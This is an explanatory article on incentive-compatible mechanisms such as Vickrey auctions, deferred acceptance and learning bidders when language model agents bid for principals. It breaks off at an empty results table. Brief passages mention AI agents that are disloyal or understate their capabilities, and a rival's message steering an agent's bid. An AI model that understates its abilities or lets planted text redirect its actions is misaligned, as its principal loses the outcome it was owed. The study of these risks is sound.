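# Incentive compatibility when the participants are language model agents

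## Truthful reporting and what its guarantee assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer does not know what each bidder would be willing to pay, and a school district does not know which schools each family likes best. Both have to ask, and people may do better by lying. A mechanism is the rule that turns their answers into an outcome and, where there is money, into payments. Leonid Hurwicz set out the idea in 1960 and added incentive compatibility in 1972, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). A mechanism is incentive-compatible if participants do best by reporting their preferences truthfully.

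The theorems that followed concern people or firms that take part directly. Increasingly, software takes part for them. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes programs built on large language models that search for goods, negotiate over them and pay, with little or no human involvement. In what follows, a language model agent is a language model that receives instructions and market information as text and returns a bid, a ranking, a ballot or a price. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Whether the classical guarantees still hold for these agents depends on what economists assumed about participants. A numerical auction example shows most of those assumptions.

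### One auction, worked through

Three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want the same second-hand printing press. It is worth 100 to Alder, 80 to Birch and 60 to Cedar (in thousands of dollars). Each firm knows only its own figure, which economists call its private value. Each sends the seller one sealed bid, which is its report. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A firm's payoff is its value minus the price if it wins, and zero if it loses. If all three bid their values, Alder wins, pays 80 and gets a payoff of 20.

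Of the two rival bids, only the higher one affects Alder's payoff, and Alder's own bid does not change it. To show whether Alder could have done better with another bid, the table compares its payoffs from bidding below, at, and above its value.

| Highest rival bid | Alder bids 85 | Alder bids 100 | Alder bids 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
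| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 85 never lowers the price Alder pays. It only makes Alder lose the press when the best rival bid is between 85 and 100, even though bidding 100 would have won it for less than it is worth. Bidding 115 adds wins only when the best rival bid is between 100 and 115, and Alder then pays more than the press is worth. Otherwise, the three bids give the same payoff. Bidding 100 is therefore never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, which makes it what economists call a dominant strategy.

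Vickrey made this argument in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and pointed out that it has a practical benefit. Alder does not need to study Birch and Cedar, so it can focus on working out what the press is worth to it. The argument depends on the winner paying the second-highest bid. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, but this is no better because bidders should then bid somewhat above their values. With rival bids of 110 and 70, Alder would lose by bidding its value of 100 and would win by bidding 115, paying only 70.

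### Truthful whatever the others do, or truthful on average

To state the property in general, call a participant's true preference v, any report it might send instead r, and the reports of everyone else s. The mechanism f turns reports into an outcome, and u(x, v) is the payoff from outcome x to a participant whose true preference is v. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every participant,

u(f(v, s), v) ≥ u(f(r, s), v) for every v, every r and every s.

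The inequality must hold for every s, whether the other participants tell the truth, lie or send noise. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives an equivalent description that is easier to remember. A strategy-proof mechanism in effect offers each participant a menu that depends only on the others' reports, then gives the participant the item its own report ranks highest. Alder's menu is "the press at 80, or nothing". Since Alder cannot change the menu, it has no reason to misreport its preferences.

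Sealed-bid sales more commonly charge the winner its own bid. In such a first-price auction, Alder gains nothing by bidding 100, because winning would leave it a payoff of zero. It has to bid less, and how much less depends on what the others will do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each participant's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Vickrey showed that when all values come from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, each of n bidders bids (n−1)/n times its value in equilibrium. He worked this out for the Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone stops it, and noted that first-price sealed bidding is the same game.

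With three bidders the fraction is two-thirds, so Alder bids about 66.7. To check this, suppose values range from 0 to 150 and both rivals bid two-thirds of theirs. A bid of b, up to 100, beats a given rival with probability b/100 and both with probability (b/100)², so Alder's expected payoff is (100 − b)(b/100)². This is 12.5 for a bid of 50 and 12.8 for a bid of 80, and it peaks at 14.8 when b is 66.7.

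Under a slightly different rule, the bidder with the highest report wins and pays two-thirds of that report. With three bidders and uniform values, this discount replaces the shading Alder would otherwise do, so Alder's best report is its true value of 100, provided that Birch and Cedar are truthful too. This auction is Bayesian incentive-compatible, meaning that truthful reporting is best on average over the others' possible preferences when the others report honestly. It is not strategy-proof, because if Birch and Cedar happened to report 60 and 30, Alder would pay 66.7 after an honest report and only 40.7 after reporting 61.

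The step from the first-price auction to this modified one is an instance of the revelation principle. If a mechanism produces certain outcomes in an equilibrium, another mechanism can produce the same outcomes by only asking participants for their preferences, then making the move each would have made in the original. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the new mechanism may also have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

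Strategy-proofness is not always possible. With unrestricted votes over three or more options, only dictatorship is strategy-proof. In other cases it is possible but costs money. Suppose three farmers would share a drainage system that costs 90 and is worth 50, 40 and 20 to them. The Clarke-Groves mechanism builds the system if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and charges each farmer the cost minus what the other two reported. The charges are 30, 20 and 0. Each farmer nets 20, the surplus of the whole project, which is why nobody gains by lying. But the charges cover only 50 of the 90 needed. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a version that balances the budget, but it makes truthful reporting the best choice only on average over what the others might report. Some participants would also prefer to stay out once they know their own values, so the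 scheme needs compulsory participation.

### Deferred acceptance

Where there are no prices, the best-known truthful procedure is deferred acceptance. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 article, described it for applicants and colleges:

1. Every applicant applies to their first choice.
2. Each college provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
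3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Each college compares the newcomers with those it is already holding, keeps the best and rejects the others, including people it held a moment ago.
4. The procedure stops when every applicant either has a provisional place or has run out of acceptable colleges. The provisional places then become final.

In *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, Roth (2007) traces the use of these algorithms to place American doctors in their first jobs and children in public schools in New York and Boston. One of Roth's examples, with school names added, shows why deferring acceptance matters. In the example, each school has one place.

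| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Ben's ranking | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Cem's ranking | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Hill's ranking | Ana | Ben | Cem |
| Lake's ranking | Cem | Ana | Ben |
| Park's ranking | Ana | Ben | Cem |

Ana applies to Lake, Ben and Cem to Hill. Hill keeps Ben and rejects Cem, who then applies to Lake. Lake prefers Cem and drops Ana. She applies to Hill, which prefers her to Ben and drops him. Ben applies to Lake, is rejected, and ends at Park. The result is Ana at Hill, Ben at Park and Cem at Lake.

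This assignment is stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Ben likes Hill better than Park, but Hill turned him down for someone it ranks higher. The same reasoning applies to every applicant in every market of this kind. Gale and Shapley also proved that each applicant does at least as well in this assignment as in any other stable one.

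Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and Roth (1982) proved that truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for the side that applies. The intuition is that Ben loses nothing by trying Hill first, because Park will judge him on the same terms if he applies there later. Truthful reporting is not always best for the schools. Suppose Hill and Lake are the only schools, Ana prefers Hill and Ben prefers Lake, while Hill prefers Ben and Lake prefers Ana. If everyone reports truthfully, both applicants get their first choice. If Hill instead declares Ana unacceptable, she applies to Lake, Lake drops Ben, and Ben goes to Hill, which prefers him. Roth also proved that no mechanism that always produces stable assignments makes truth-telling dominant for both sides.

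### A participant that is a function of text

Everything so far treats the participant as one thing that has a preference and sends a report. A language model agent separates the two. The principal has the preference v. The agent has only text, and its behaviour is a function

a = A(instructions, market data, other people's messages),

where a is the bid or ranking that goes into the mechanism. The principal, for its part, lives with the outcome and receives u(f(a, s), v). Strategy-proofness implies that a = v is the best action. It puts no restriction whatever on A.

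In the auction experiments in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), the input is a single self-contained prompt that names the bidder and its opponents, explains the rules, gives the private value as a number and prescribes an answer format. The model returns a short plan and a bid. Because the experimenters sample with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different bids, so strictly speaking A returns a probability distribution over actions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a setup closer to bargaining. A system prompt holds each agent's valuation, and agents exchange offers, counter-offers, acceptances and disclosures, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. A can change even when the mechanism is fixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) lists the model's reading of the rules, the computation available for reasoning,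 and its instructions among the factors that can change an agent's strategy.

The classical guarantee is worth as much to a principal as to a bidder acting in person only if five conditions hold: the agent pursues the principal's preferences, it recognises the optimal report, nobody else shapes its report, participants act separately, and each participant has one identity.

Long before language models, Vickrey noted that an employee handling a sale for a government or a large corporation might have weak reasons to serve the employer, and suggested publishing the final terms. There is more reason to doubt a language model's loyalty, because its developers did not write its preferences down anywhere. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat both the agent's preferences and its capabilities as unknown, and look for rules that make it report honestly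 and then do as instructed. They assume that an agent can understate its capabilities but not overstate them. In a stylised example, the designer does as well as with full knowledge of the agent if more capable agents are less biased, but gains nothing from asking the agent about itself if they are more biased. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, studies when the principal benefits from being honest with the agent.

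A perfectly loyal agent can still miss the right bid. The table for Alder's auction is true whether or not anyone has worked it out, and people have long bid too high in laboratory second-price auctions. Zhu and colleagues found errors in the other direction: all four models they tested bid below value on average. That is evidence about those models, which the experimenters picked because they still made mistakes, and the more capable models they also tried were already close to truthful play. Still, it is enough to show that a dominant strategy does not enforce itself. (Some formats go further and make the truthful choice visibly safe at every step, a property called obvious strategy-proofness.)

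The functional notation is useful for describing outside influence. The strategy-proofness inequality includes rivals only through s, the reports they send to the mechanism, but A also depends on text that rivals write and the agent reads. Suppose Birch sends a message that leads Alder's agent to bid 70. Birch wins at 70 and gains 10, and Alder loses the 20 it would have gained. The auction rule remains strategy-proof because the inequality has no term for Birch's influence on Alder's report.

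The guarantee assumes that participants act separately, because the inequality covers a change to only one report at a time. Vickrey stated explicitly that the argument assumes no collusion. If Birch agrees not to bid, Alder pays Cedar's 60 instead of Birch's 80, and the two firms can split the 20 saved.

The identity assumption can fail when one parent files the school rankings for both Ana and Ben. If Ben's list names only Park, no child displaces another. Ana moves up to Lake, her first choice, Cem gets Hill, and Ben gets Park, where he would have ended up anyway. The parent gains by controlling two reports, although neither child could have gained by misreporting alone. In an auction, the seller can undermine truthful bidding. Vickrey described a shill who puts in a late bid just under the top one. If Alder bids 100 and the shill bids 99, Alder keeps 1. Had Alder bid 85, the shill would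 have bid 84 and Alder would have kept 16, so shading pays. "Whatever the others do" covers any fixed reports by others, but not a report written after seeing one's own. Vickrey's remedy was to have a trustworthy third party collect all the bids and deliver them together.

### When the other participants err

Suppose Alder's agent works correctly, but Birch's misreads its instructions and bids 120. Birch wins and pays 100 for a press it values at 80. Alder gets nothing, but truthful bidding was still its best choice, since winning would have meant paying 120. The outcome is inefficient, however, because Alder values the press more than Birch does. If Birch's agent bids 30 instead, Alder wins the press at a price of 60, and the seller collects 20 less than if Birch had bid truthfully.

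Strategy-proofness means that a participant can do no better than report truthfully, whatever the others report. It therefore holds for any participant whose own agent is sound, even when other agents make errors. Those errors can still lower the participant's payoff, as when Alder's fell from 20 to zero. Efficiency, revenue and stability, however, are properties of the outcome, which depends on what everyone actually reports.

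The same distinction applies to the school example. Suppose Ana's agent ranks Park first by mistake, so Ana goes to Park, Ben to Hill and Cem to Lake. Ben has his first choice. Cem would rather have Hill, but Hill ranks Ben above him and no list he could submit would get him in. Honest ranking has therefore served both boys as well as any other list could. But deferred acceptance guarantees stability only for the preferences people state, as Roth's definition makes clear. The assignment is stable under the submitted lists but not under the true preferences, because Ana would rather be at Hill and Hill ranks her first.

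A Bayesian guarantee gives a sound participant less protection, because other participants' mistakes can stop truthful reporting from being its best policy. In the earlier auction, where the winner pays two-thirds of its own report and values range from 0 to 150, truthful reporting is optimal if the others are truthful. If the agents for Birch and Cedar instead report half their principals' values, no rival report can exceed 75. An honest report of 100 then wins for certain and costs Alder 66.7, but a report just over 75 also wins for certain and costs about 50. Not every error has this effect. If the rivals overstate their values by half, 100 is still Alder's best report because the values are uniformly distributed, though Alder wins less often.

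Alder would have to study its rivals' software to know which kind of error it faces, work that the second-price rule makes unnecessary. Vickrey made a similar point about human bidders. He guessed that Dutch auctions, and by extension first-price ones, allocate goods reasonably well when the bidders are alike and sophisticated, and relatively badly when some of them fail to find the equilibrium strategy.

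## Telling one's own agent the truth

A firm that bids in person makes one report, its bid to the auction. If an agent bids for the firm, there is also an earlier report, from the firm to the agent. Strategy-proofness covers only the report to the auction. Whether the firm should be candid with its own agent depends on what the agent does with the information.

Suppose Alder's agent bids whatever value Alder reports to it. In a second-price auction, Alder should report its true value of 100, because that is also its best bid. In the first-price auction worked out earlier, Alder's best bid was 66.7, so it should report 66.7. If the agent instead bids two-thirds of whatever value it receives, Alder should report its true value in the first-price auction too.

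Dube turns this into a general rule. A principal can obtain only those bids that some report to its agent would produce, so the most it can gain by misreporting is

W = (payoff from the best bid that any report would produce) − (payoff from the bid that the honest report produces).

Dube calls W the agent's within-range regret. Telling the agent the truth is optimal exactly when W is zero. But a W of zero doesn't mean the agent is good. For example, an agent that always bids 10 has a W of zero because no lie can change its bid.

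The rule follows almost directly from the definitions, and it takes the rivals' bidding as given. That assumption is often unrealistic in online advertising. According to *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026), a large and growing share of buyers leave the bidding to automated agents, and the platform that runs the auction supplies many of these agents. The agents adapt to past results, which depend on what the other agents did.

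### Agents that learn from past auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied this situation. Each principal tells its agent what an item is worth, and the agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. They never bid above the value they were given, and they try to minimise regret. An agent's regret after T auctions is

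R = max over b of Σ u(b, sₜ) − Σ u(bₜ, sₜ),

where bₜ is its bid in auction t, sₜ is what its rivals bid, and u is its payoff. In words, R compares the agent's earnings with those of the best single bid it could have repeated throughout. Suppose an item is worth 10, the best rival bids in three second-price auctions are 4, 7 and 9, and the agent bids 5 each time. It wins once and earns 6. Bidding 10 throughout would have earned 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so its regret is 4. An algorithm minimises regret if R/T goes to zero as the auctions continue.

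One such algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts with equal weight on every allowed bid and picks bids at random in proportion to their weights. After each auction it adjusts every bid's weight according to what that bid would have earned.

Now suppose that an advertising slot is worth 0.4 to one advertiser, Dale, and 0.5 to another, Elm. If both are honest with their agents, Elm's agent soon learns to bid above 0.4, and Dale wins almost nothing. But suppose Dale tells its agent that the slot is worth 1:

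1. At first both agents bid more or less at random. Elm's agent bids its maximum of 0.5 often enough for Dale's agent to discover that higher bids always win.
2. After a limited number of auctions, Dale's agent practically stops bidding 0.5 or less.
3. From then on, Elm's agent loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5.
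4. Dale wins every time and pays whatever Elm's agent happened to bid. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the average price was about 0.27.

Dale therefore gains about 0.13 per auction by lying to its own agent, while Elm, which values the slots more, wins almost none of them. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that whenever two multiplicative-weights agents have different reported values, the agent with the higher value ends up winning and pays an average price strictly below the lower value. Bigger exaggerations also increase Dale's gain, because they leave Elm's agent with fewer of the early wins that would have taught it to bid high.

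This is consistent with Vickrey's argument, which holds the rival's bid fixed. Here, Dale's report changes what Elm's agent learns and therefore what it bids later.

Elm can respond by exaggerating too. When Dale's report is very high, the price is close to half of Elm's report, so Dale no longer gains by exaggerating if Elm reports 0.8 or more. Kolumbus and Nisan found a range of equilibria in this game between the principals and no natural way to choose among them, so they could not predict the seller's revenue.

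A first-price auction removes the incentive to lie to one's own agent. Dale's agent now pays its own bid, so it tries to bid the least that will still win. If it keeps winning at 0.3, Elm's agent finds that bidding 0.31 would have earned 0.19, and starts bidding that. The price climbs to about 0.5, where Elm's agent has nothing left to gain. In the second-price auction, Elm's agent never had this opportunity, because Dale's agent could bid far above 0.5 without paying more.

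| Dale's report to its agent | Repeated second-price auction | Repeated first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | Loses, gains 0 | Loses, gains 0 |
| 1 | Wins at about 0.27, gains about 0.13 | Wins at about 0.5, loses about 0.1 |

For the principals, the first-price auction between agents works like an ordinary second-price auction, so they should tell their agents their true values. The proof covers two agents with "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a bid that has done much worse than another so far. It also assumes that the pattern of bids settles down, though Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from simulations that the multiplicative weights algorithm does not need this assumption. Other regret-minimising algorithms can produce different outcomes. If two agents with values of 1 always match each other's bids, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, neither has any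 regret, yet the average price is about 0.46, compared with 1 in a second-price auction.

The result also does not extend to a first-price auction for two slots, one of which gets half the clicks of the other. If two principals have the same true value, one should report as high a value as possible and the other should report about 0.54 times its true value. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both report honestly.

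Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), finds the same incentive to misreport outside auctions. Two firms each produce at a cost of 1/2 per unit and sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. If both tell their agents the truth, each ends up producing 1/6 and earning 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. But if both firms misreport, they end up claiming costs of 2/5 and earning only 1/50 each. Lying to the agent works as a commitment because the agent will behave like a low-cost producer and the rival's agent will adapt to it. For the same reason, even a player with a dominant strategy can sometimes profit from misinforming its agent.

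### Repairing the auction or the algorithm

The second-price example goes wrong because Elm's agent stops learning once it always loses. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) found that this is a general problem with deterministic truthful auctions. If the agents use multiplicative weights and the winner's agent learns at least as fast as the loser's, the loser's agent keeps bidding below its value on average, however long the series. If the loser's agent learns faster, it comes to bid truthfully in many such auctions, including second-price ones.

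Their remedy is to add some randomness, so that a truthful bid is strictly better than any other, even for a bidder who would normally lose. Suppose that in a few auctions the seller picks one bidder at random, draws a random price between 0 and 1, and sells to that bidder at that price if the bid is at least as high. When Elm is picked, Elm earns 0.125 on average by bidding 0.5 and 0.105 by bidding 0.3. Elm's agent can now learn to bid 0.5, and Dale can no longer win at a low price by exaggerating.

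The seller occasionally forgoes selling to the higher bidder, but over a long enough series it earns more than it would from a second-price auction with a minimum price. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the seller's revenue with what honest bidders would have paid. If the seller must use the same auction throughout, the shortfall grows roughly like T^(3/4), where T is the number of auctions. If it can switch once, from a randomised auction to a second-price one at a time fixed in advance, the shortfall grows only like √T. For 10,000 auctions, these rates give 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. If values change from one auction to the next, sellers may not need the added randomness, since each agent then wins sometimes and keeps learning.

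The alternative is to change the agents. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, considered a buyer whose value changes from auction to auction and whose rivals may bid in any pattern. Such a buyer can gain by misleading a mean-based agent even in a first-price auction. This does not conflict with Kolumbus and Nisan's result, which assumed constant values and two mean-based agents. Kumar and colleagues proved that the gain nearly disappears if the agent uses a version of online gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the bidding strategy in the direction that would have increased the last payoff. Over T auctions, the buyer gains at most order √T in total from any misreport, so the gain per auction shrinks towards zero as T grows.

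The same algorithm, gradient ascent, also protects the buyer from the seller. A seller facing a mean-based agent can earn more than the best one-off auction would bring in by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it gradually, but this does not work against gradient ascent. Earlier designs relied on keeping "swap regret" low, which is a measure of how much better the agent would have done by replacing one of its bids with another every time it made it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) credits 2019 work with the proof that low swap regret prevents manipulation in general games. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, showed that any regret-minimising algorithm can give the same protection against the seller if it receives its feedback in the right form, even when the auction format changes every round. Zhao's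 result limits the seller's revenue but does not establish that buyers should be honest with their agents.

These theorems all concern learning algorithms, which keep numerical scores for possible bids or strategies and update them over thousands of auctions, so none of the proofs applies to a language model that reads a prompt and returns a bid. The commitment argument is more general because it requires only a rival that adapts. If Elm's agent were a language model that read the results of past auctions and stopped trying, Dale could profit in much the same way, but the proofs don't establish whether it would stop.

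### When the report is a prompt

Dube's rule applies to language models because it works for any agent that turns reports into bids in a fixed way. In July 2026, Dube tested 25 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, as bidders in a first-price auction. The single rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half the client's value. Dube then applied a cap, unknown to the models, that left bids up to 40 unchanged and kept only 40% of any amount above 40.

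For a client with a value of 200, a model that chose the best bid would bid 100. The cap cut this to 64, reducing the expected payoff from 33.3 to 29.0. If the client had claimed a value of 380, the model would have bid 190, and the cap would have cut that to 100, the best bid for the client's true value. Exaggerating raised the client's expected payoff with all 25 models. Seventeen of them bid half the reported value at every report, up to the 300 limit, and for these the best report averaged 1.76 times the true value.

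That agreement also shows that the result depends little on the models. Once a model bids half of what it is told, the gain from lying follows from the cap's formula. Dube meant the cap to represent safety training but did not measure whether any model's real training has this effect.

Dube also proved a more general result about restrictions on agents. If a restriction prevents an honest report from producing the best bid, but some other report can still produce it, honesty is not optimal. A hard limit of 40 made honesty optimal for all 25 models, but only by ruling out the better bids, at an average cost of 16.2. Honesty also remained optimal when the model itself chose among permitted bids that included the best one. Four of the five models Dube tested this way chose correctly after an honest report, while GPT-4o bid too high.

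These experiments reduce the prompt to a single number. Real instructions also contain goals, warnings and a tone, and it is often unclear what an honest version would be. An instruction to bid aggressively is neither true nor false. Quanyan Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, avoids the problem by treating the prompt itself as the principal's move. Two prompts x and y are in equilibrium if

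U₁(x, y) ≥ U₁(x′, y) for every prompt x′, and U₂(x, y) ≥ U₂(x, y′) for every prompt y′,

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' expected payoffs from the actions their models take. If each principal has a finite list of prompts and may choose among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists. This is Nash's theorem with prompts in place of actions.

A principal can do no better through prompts than by choosing actions directly, and may do worse, because a model may be unable to produce the behaviour the principal wants. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose every available prompt makes the model play rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. A rival who always plays paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the principal's agent loses on average even with the best available prompt.

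Zhu's definition identifies prompts that nobody would want to change, but it does not define a truthful prompt, so it cannot be used to determine whether principals benefit from telling their agents the truth. It also assumes that principals can find the best prompt, while actual principals seem to differ considerably in what they get from their agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments with human subjects by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes still varied substantially between principals after delegation.

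Principals choose their agent's model and tools as well as its prompt. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that a mediator should step in when principals make these choices. In their example, two parties bargain through agents. Each can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used strong models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but neither can bring about this outcome alone.

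If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, and the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off, so it would have reason to oppose the ban. The figures come from formulas that Madmon and Tennenholtz chose for illustration.

A mediator can also influence principals by promising a payment that it never has to make. Suppose that two principals must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structure, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first principal a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and the second does not. Language is now the first principal's best choice whatever the second does, so the second also chooses language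 and the mediator pays nothing. The promise solves this coordination problem between principals, but it would not remove a principal's incentive to mislead its own agent.

### Passing the preferences on

In the cases so far, the principal knew its own value and could state it as a number. But six items for sale make 63 possible bundles, and few people could put a price on each. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested proxies, agents that question a person about their preferences among bundles and then bid on their behalf. They simulated 27 bidders, in groups of three, in auctions of electronics, jams and chutneys, or scooters and bikes. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, for both the proxies and the people.

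Efficiency here is the total value of the final allocation as a share of the maximum. A conventional proxy, which asked only what bundles were worth and which ones the person wanted at given prices, needed about ten interactions per person to reach 75% efficiency. A language model proxy that also guessed the values of bundles it had not asked about needed four, and one that began with an open question in ordinary language needed two. A hybrid that switched to the conventional method after ten rounds eventually reached the best allocation, but it needed about ten more interactions than the conventional proxy to learn a person's values exactly.

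Huang and colleagues assumed that people tell their proxies the truth, but their auction gives people a reason not to. It sets the price of each bundle at the value the proxy has reported for it, so a bidder whose proxy reports the exact value gains nothing from winning, just as in a first-price auction. The proxies also reduced every value they guessed by a quarter to avoid overpaying.

In course allocation, a student's written description of their preferences can replace most of the questions they would otherwise have to answer. Some business schools use Course Match, which satisfies a slightly relaxed form of strategy-proofness, but students make mistakes when they enter their preferences. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had each simulated student write one description. A language model read it and answered about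 300 questions about which of two sets of courses the student would prefer. The researchers then used the answers to correct a statistical model of the student's preferences.

The students' schedules were worth 19.3% more to them than schedules based on their original entries alone. Having students answer 20 such questions themselves raised the value by 14.2%. The proxy, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, answered about 72% of the questions correctly when it had to reason through a template first, and 60% without the template. Even with the template, 26% of students ended up with a worse schedule than before.

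Soumalias and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters by replacing the model with a simulated one that made random mistakes at a rate they chose.

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the student's schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

In theory, any accuracy above 50% is enough for the student's true preferences to fit the answers best. But with a few hundred answers, a proxy that was right 55% of the time did more harm than good. The real model, which was right 72% of the time, also helped less than the simulated one at 70%. This may be because its mistakes followed a pattern, although the margins of error overlap slightly. A newer model, o1, exceeded 80% in a short trial that the researchers stopped because of the cost. The experiment gave every course unlimited places, so students did not compete and could not have gained by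 describing their preferences strategically.

In a negotiation, the agent may also reveal too much. If Alder tells its agent that it would pay up to 100 and the agent discloses this, the seller will ask for 100. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures the cost of such leaks with a simulated counterparty whose concessions depend, by fixed rules, on what the agent reveals. Dube advises principals whose agents may not be loyal to tell those agents just enough for them to be able to take the best action.

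A proxy's errors undermine truthfulness more when the principal can predict them. Suppose Alder, with its value of 100, is in a second-price auction where the best rival bid is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 150. A bid of b earns (100b − b²/2)/150 on average, which peaks at 33.3 when b is 100. An agent that takes a quarter off every value bids 75 and earns 31.3, and Alder can recover the difference by telling the agent that its value is 133. The auction is still strategy-proof, but Alder does better by lying to its agent. If the agent instead bids 20 too much or 20 too little with equal probability, Alder earns 32.0 on average by reporting honestly and could not earn more with any other report.

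A participant gains little by lying to an agent whose errors are small. Dube proved that if honest reports lead the agent to bids whose expected payoff is within ε of the best possible, misreporting can add at most ε, as long as the rivals' agents do not change their behaviour. An accuracy figure such as 72% provides no such bound, because it measures how often the agent makes errors but not how much payoff each one loses. W can be estimated from a sample of the agent's bids, but the estimate may no longer hold once the provider updates the model. If a new version of Alder's agent stopped cutting reported values by a quarter, Alder's usual claim of 133 would produce a bid of 133, and Alder would overpay whenever the best rival bid fell between 100 and 133.

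## How language models bid in auctions

A principal has to know its agent's errors to allow for them, and measuring the error in a bid requires knowing the right bid. This is rarely possible in a real auction because bidders keep their values private. Economists who study human bidders solved this problem by assigning the values. An experimenter promises to buy a token from a subject for $30 if the subject wins it, so the subject has a reason to bid as if the token were worth $30. The experimenter can then compare that bid with the one that theory recommends. Vernon Smith set out this method of induced values in 1976.

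With a language model, the experimenter writes the value into the prompt and instructs the model to maximise its expected profit. The model receives no money, so the method relies on it following the instruction. If it bids badly, the experimenter can't tell from the bid alone whether it misunderstood the auction or pursued something other than profit. In another respect, the method suits models even better than people, because the experiment closely resembles an agent's real job of reading a value and an objective in a prompt and returning a bid. But the prompt gives the value as an exact number, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty of telling the agent what one wants.

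Some researchers run these experiments because they want a cheap substitute for human subjects. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) reports spending less than $400 on the main experiments and estimates that a comparable human study would cost about $15,000. Other researchers want to know how a market would work if models did the bidding. A model that always bids correctly is ideal for a principal who has it bid on their behalf, but an auction designer who wants to predict how people bid needs a model that makes the same mistakes they do.

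### Five models in seven auctions

Shah and colleagues wrote mainly for designers. They tested three large models that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one reasoning model (GPT-5-mini) and one small open model (Llama 3 8B). The newest dates from August 2025, so the results describe older models. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against each other.

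The seven settings differ in the payment rule and in what bidders know:

- In two sealed-bid auctions, one first-price and one second-price, each bidder had an independent private value between 0 and 49.
- In a second-price auction and two ascending clock auctions, each private value was the sum of a shared part and an individual part, so a bidder with a high value could expect its rivals to have high values too. The open clock told bidders when others left, and the closed clock did not.
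- In another first-price and another second-price auction, the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of its value.

To compare errors across formats, Shah and colleagues used a scaled deviation:

Δ = 100 × (average distance between the bid and the benchmark bid) / (average benchmark bid).

With private values, the benchmark is the bidder's value in a second-price or clock auction, and the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction. Suppose a model with values of 10, 20 and 30 in three second-price auctions bids 9, 20 and 26. Its errors are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67. The average benchmark is 20, so Δ is 8.3%. If it made the same bids in three-bidder first-price auctions, the benchmarks would be two-thirds of its values, its average error would be 5, and Δ would be 37.5%.

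The human figures are partly reconstructed, because published experiments seldom include every bid. For the private-value settings, Shah and colleagues assumed a mixture of people who bid about right, too much or too little, and chose the proportions to match the published results. In a 2017 second-price experiment by Shengwu Li, for example, about 50% of bids were truthful and 40% were too high, leaving 10% too low. Shah and colleagues then varied their assumptions to get a plausible range for each of these settings.

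| Setting | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
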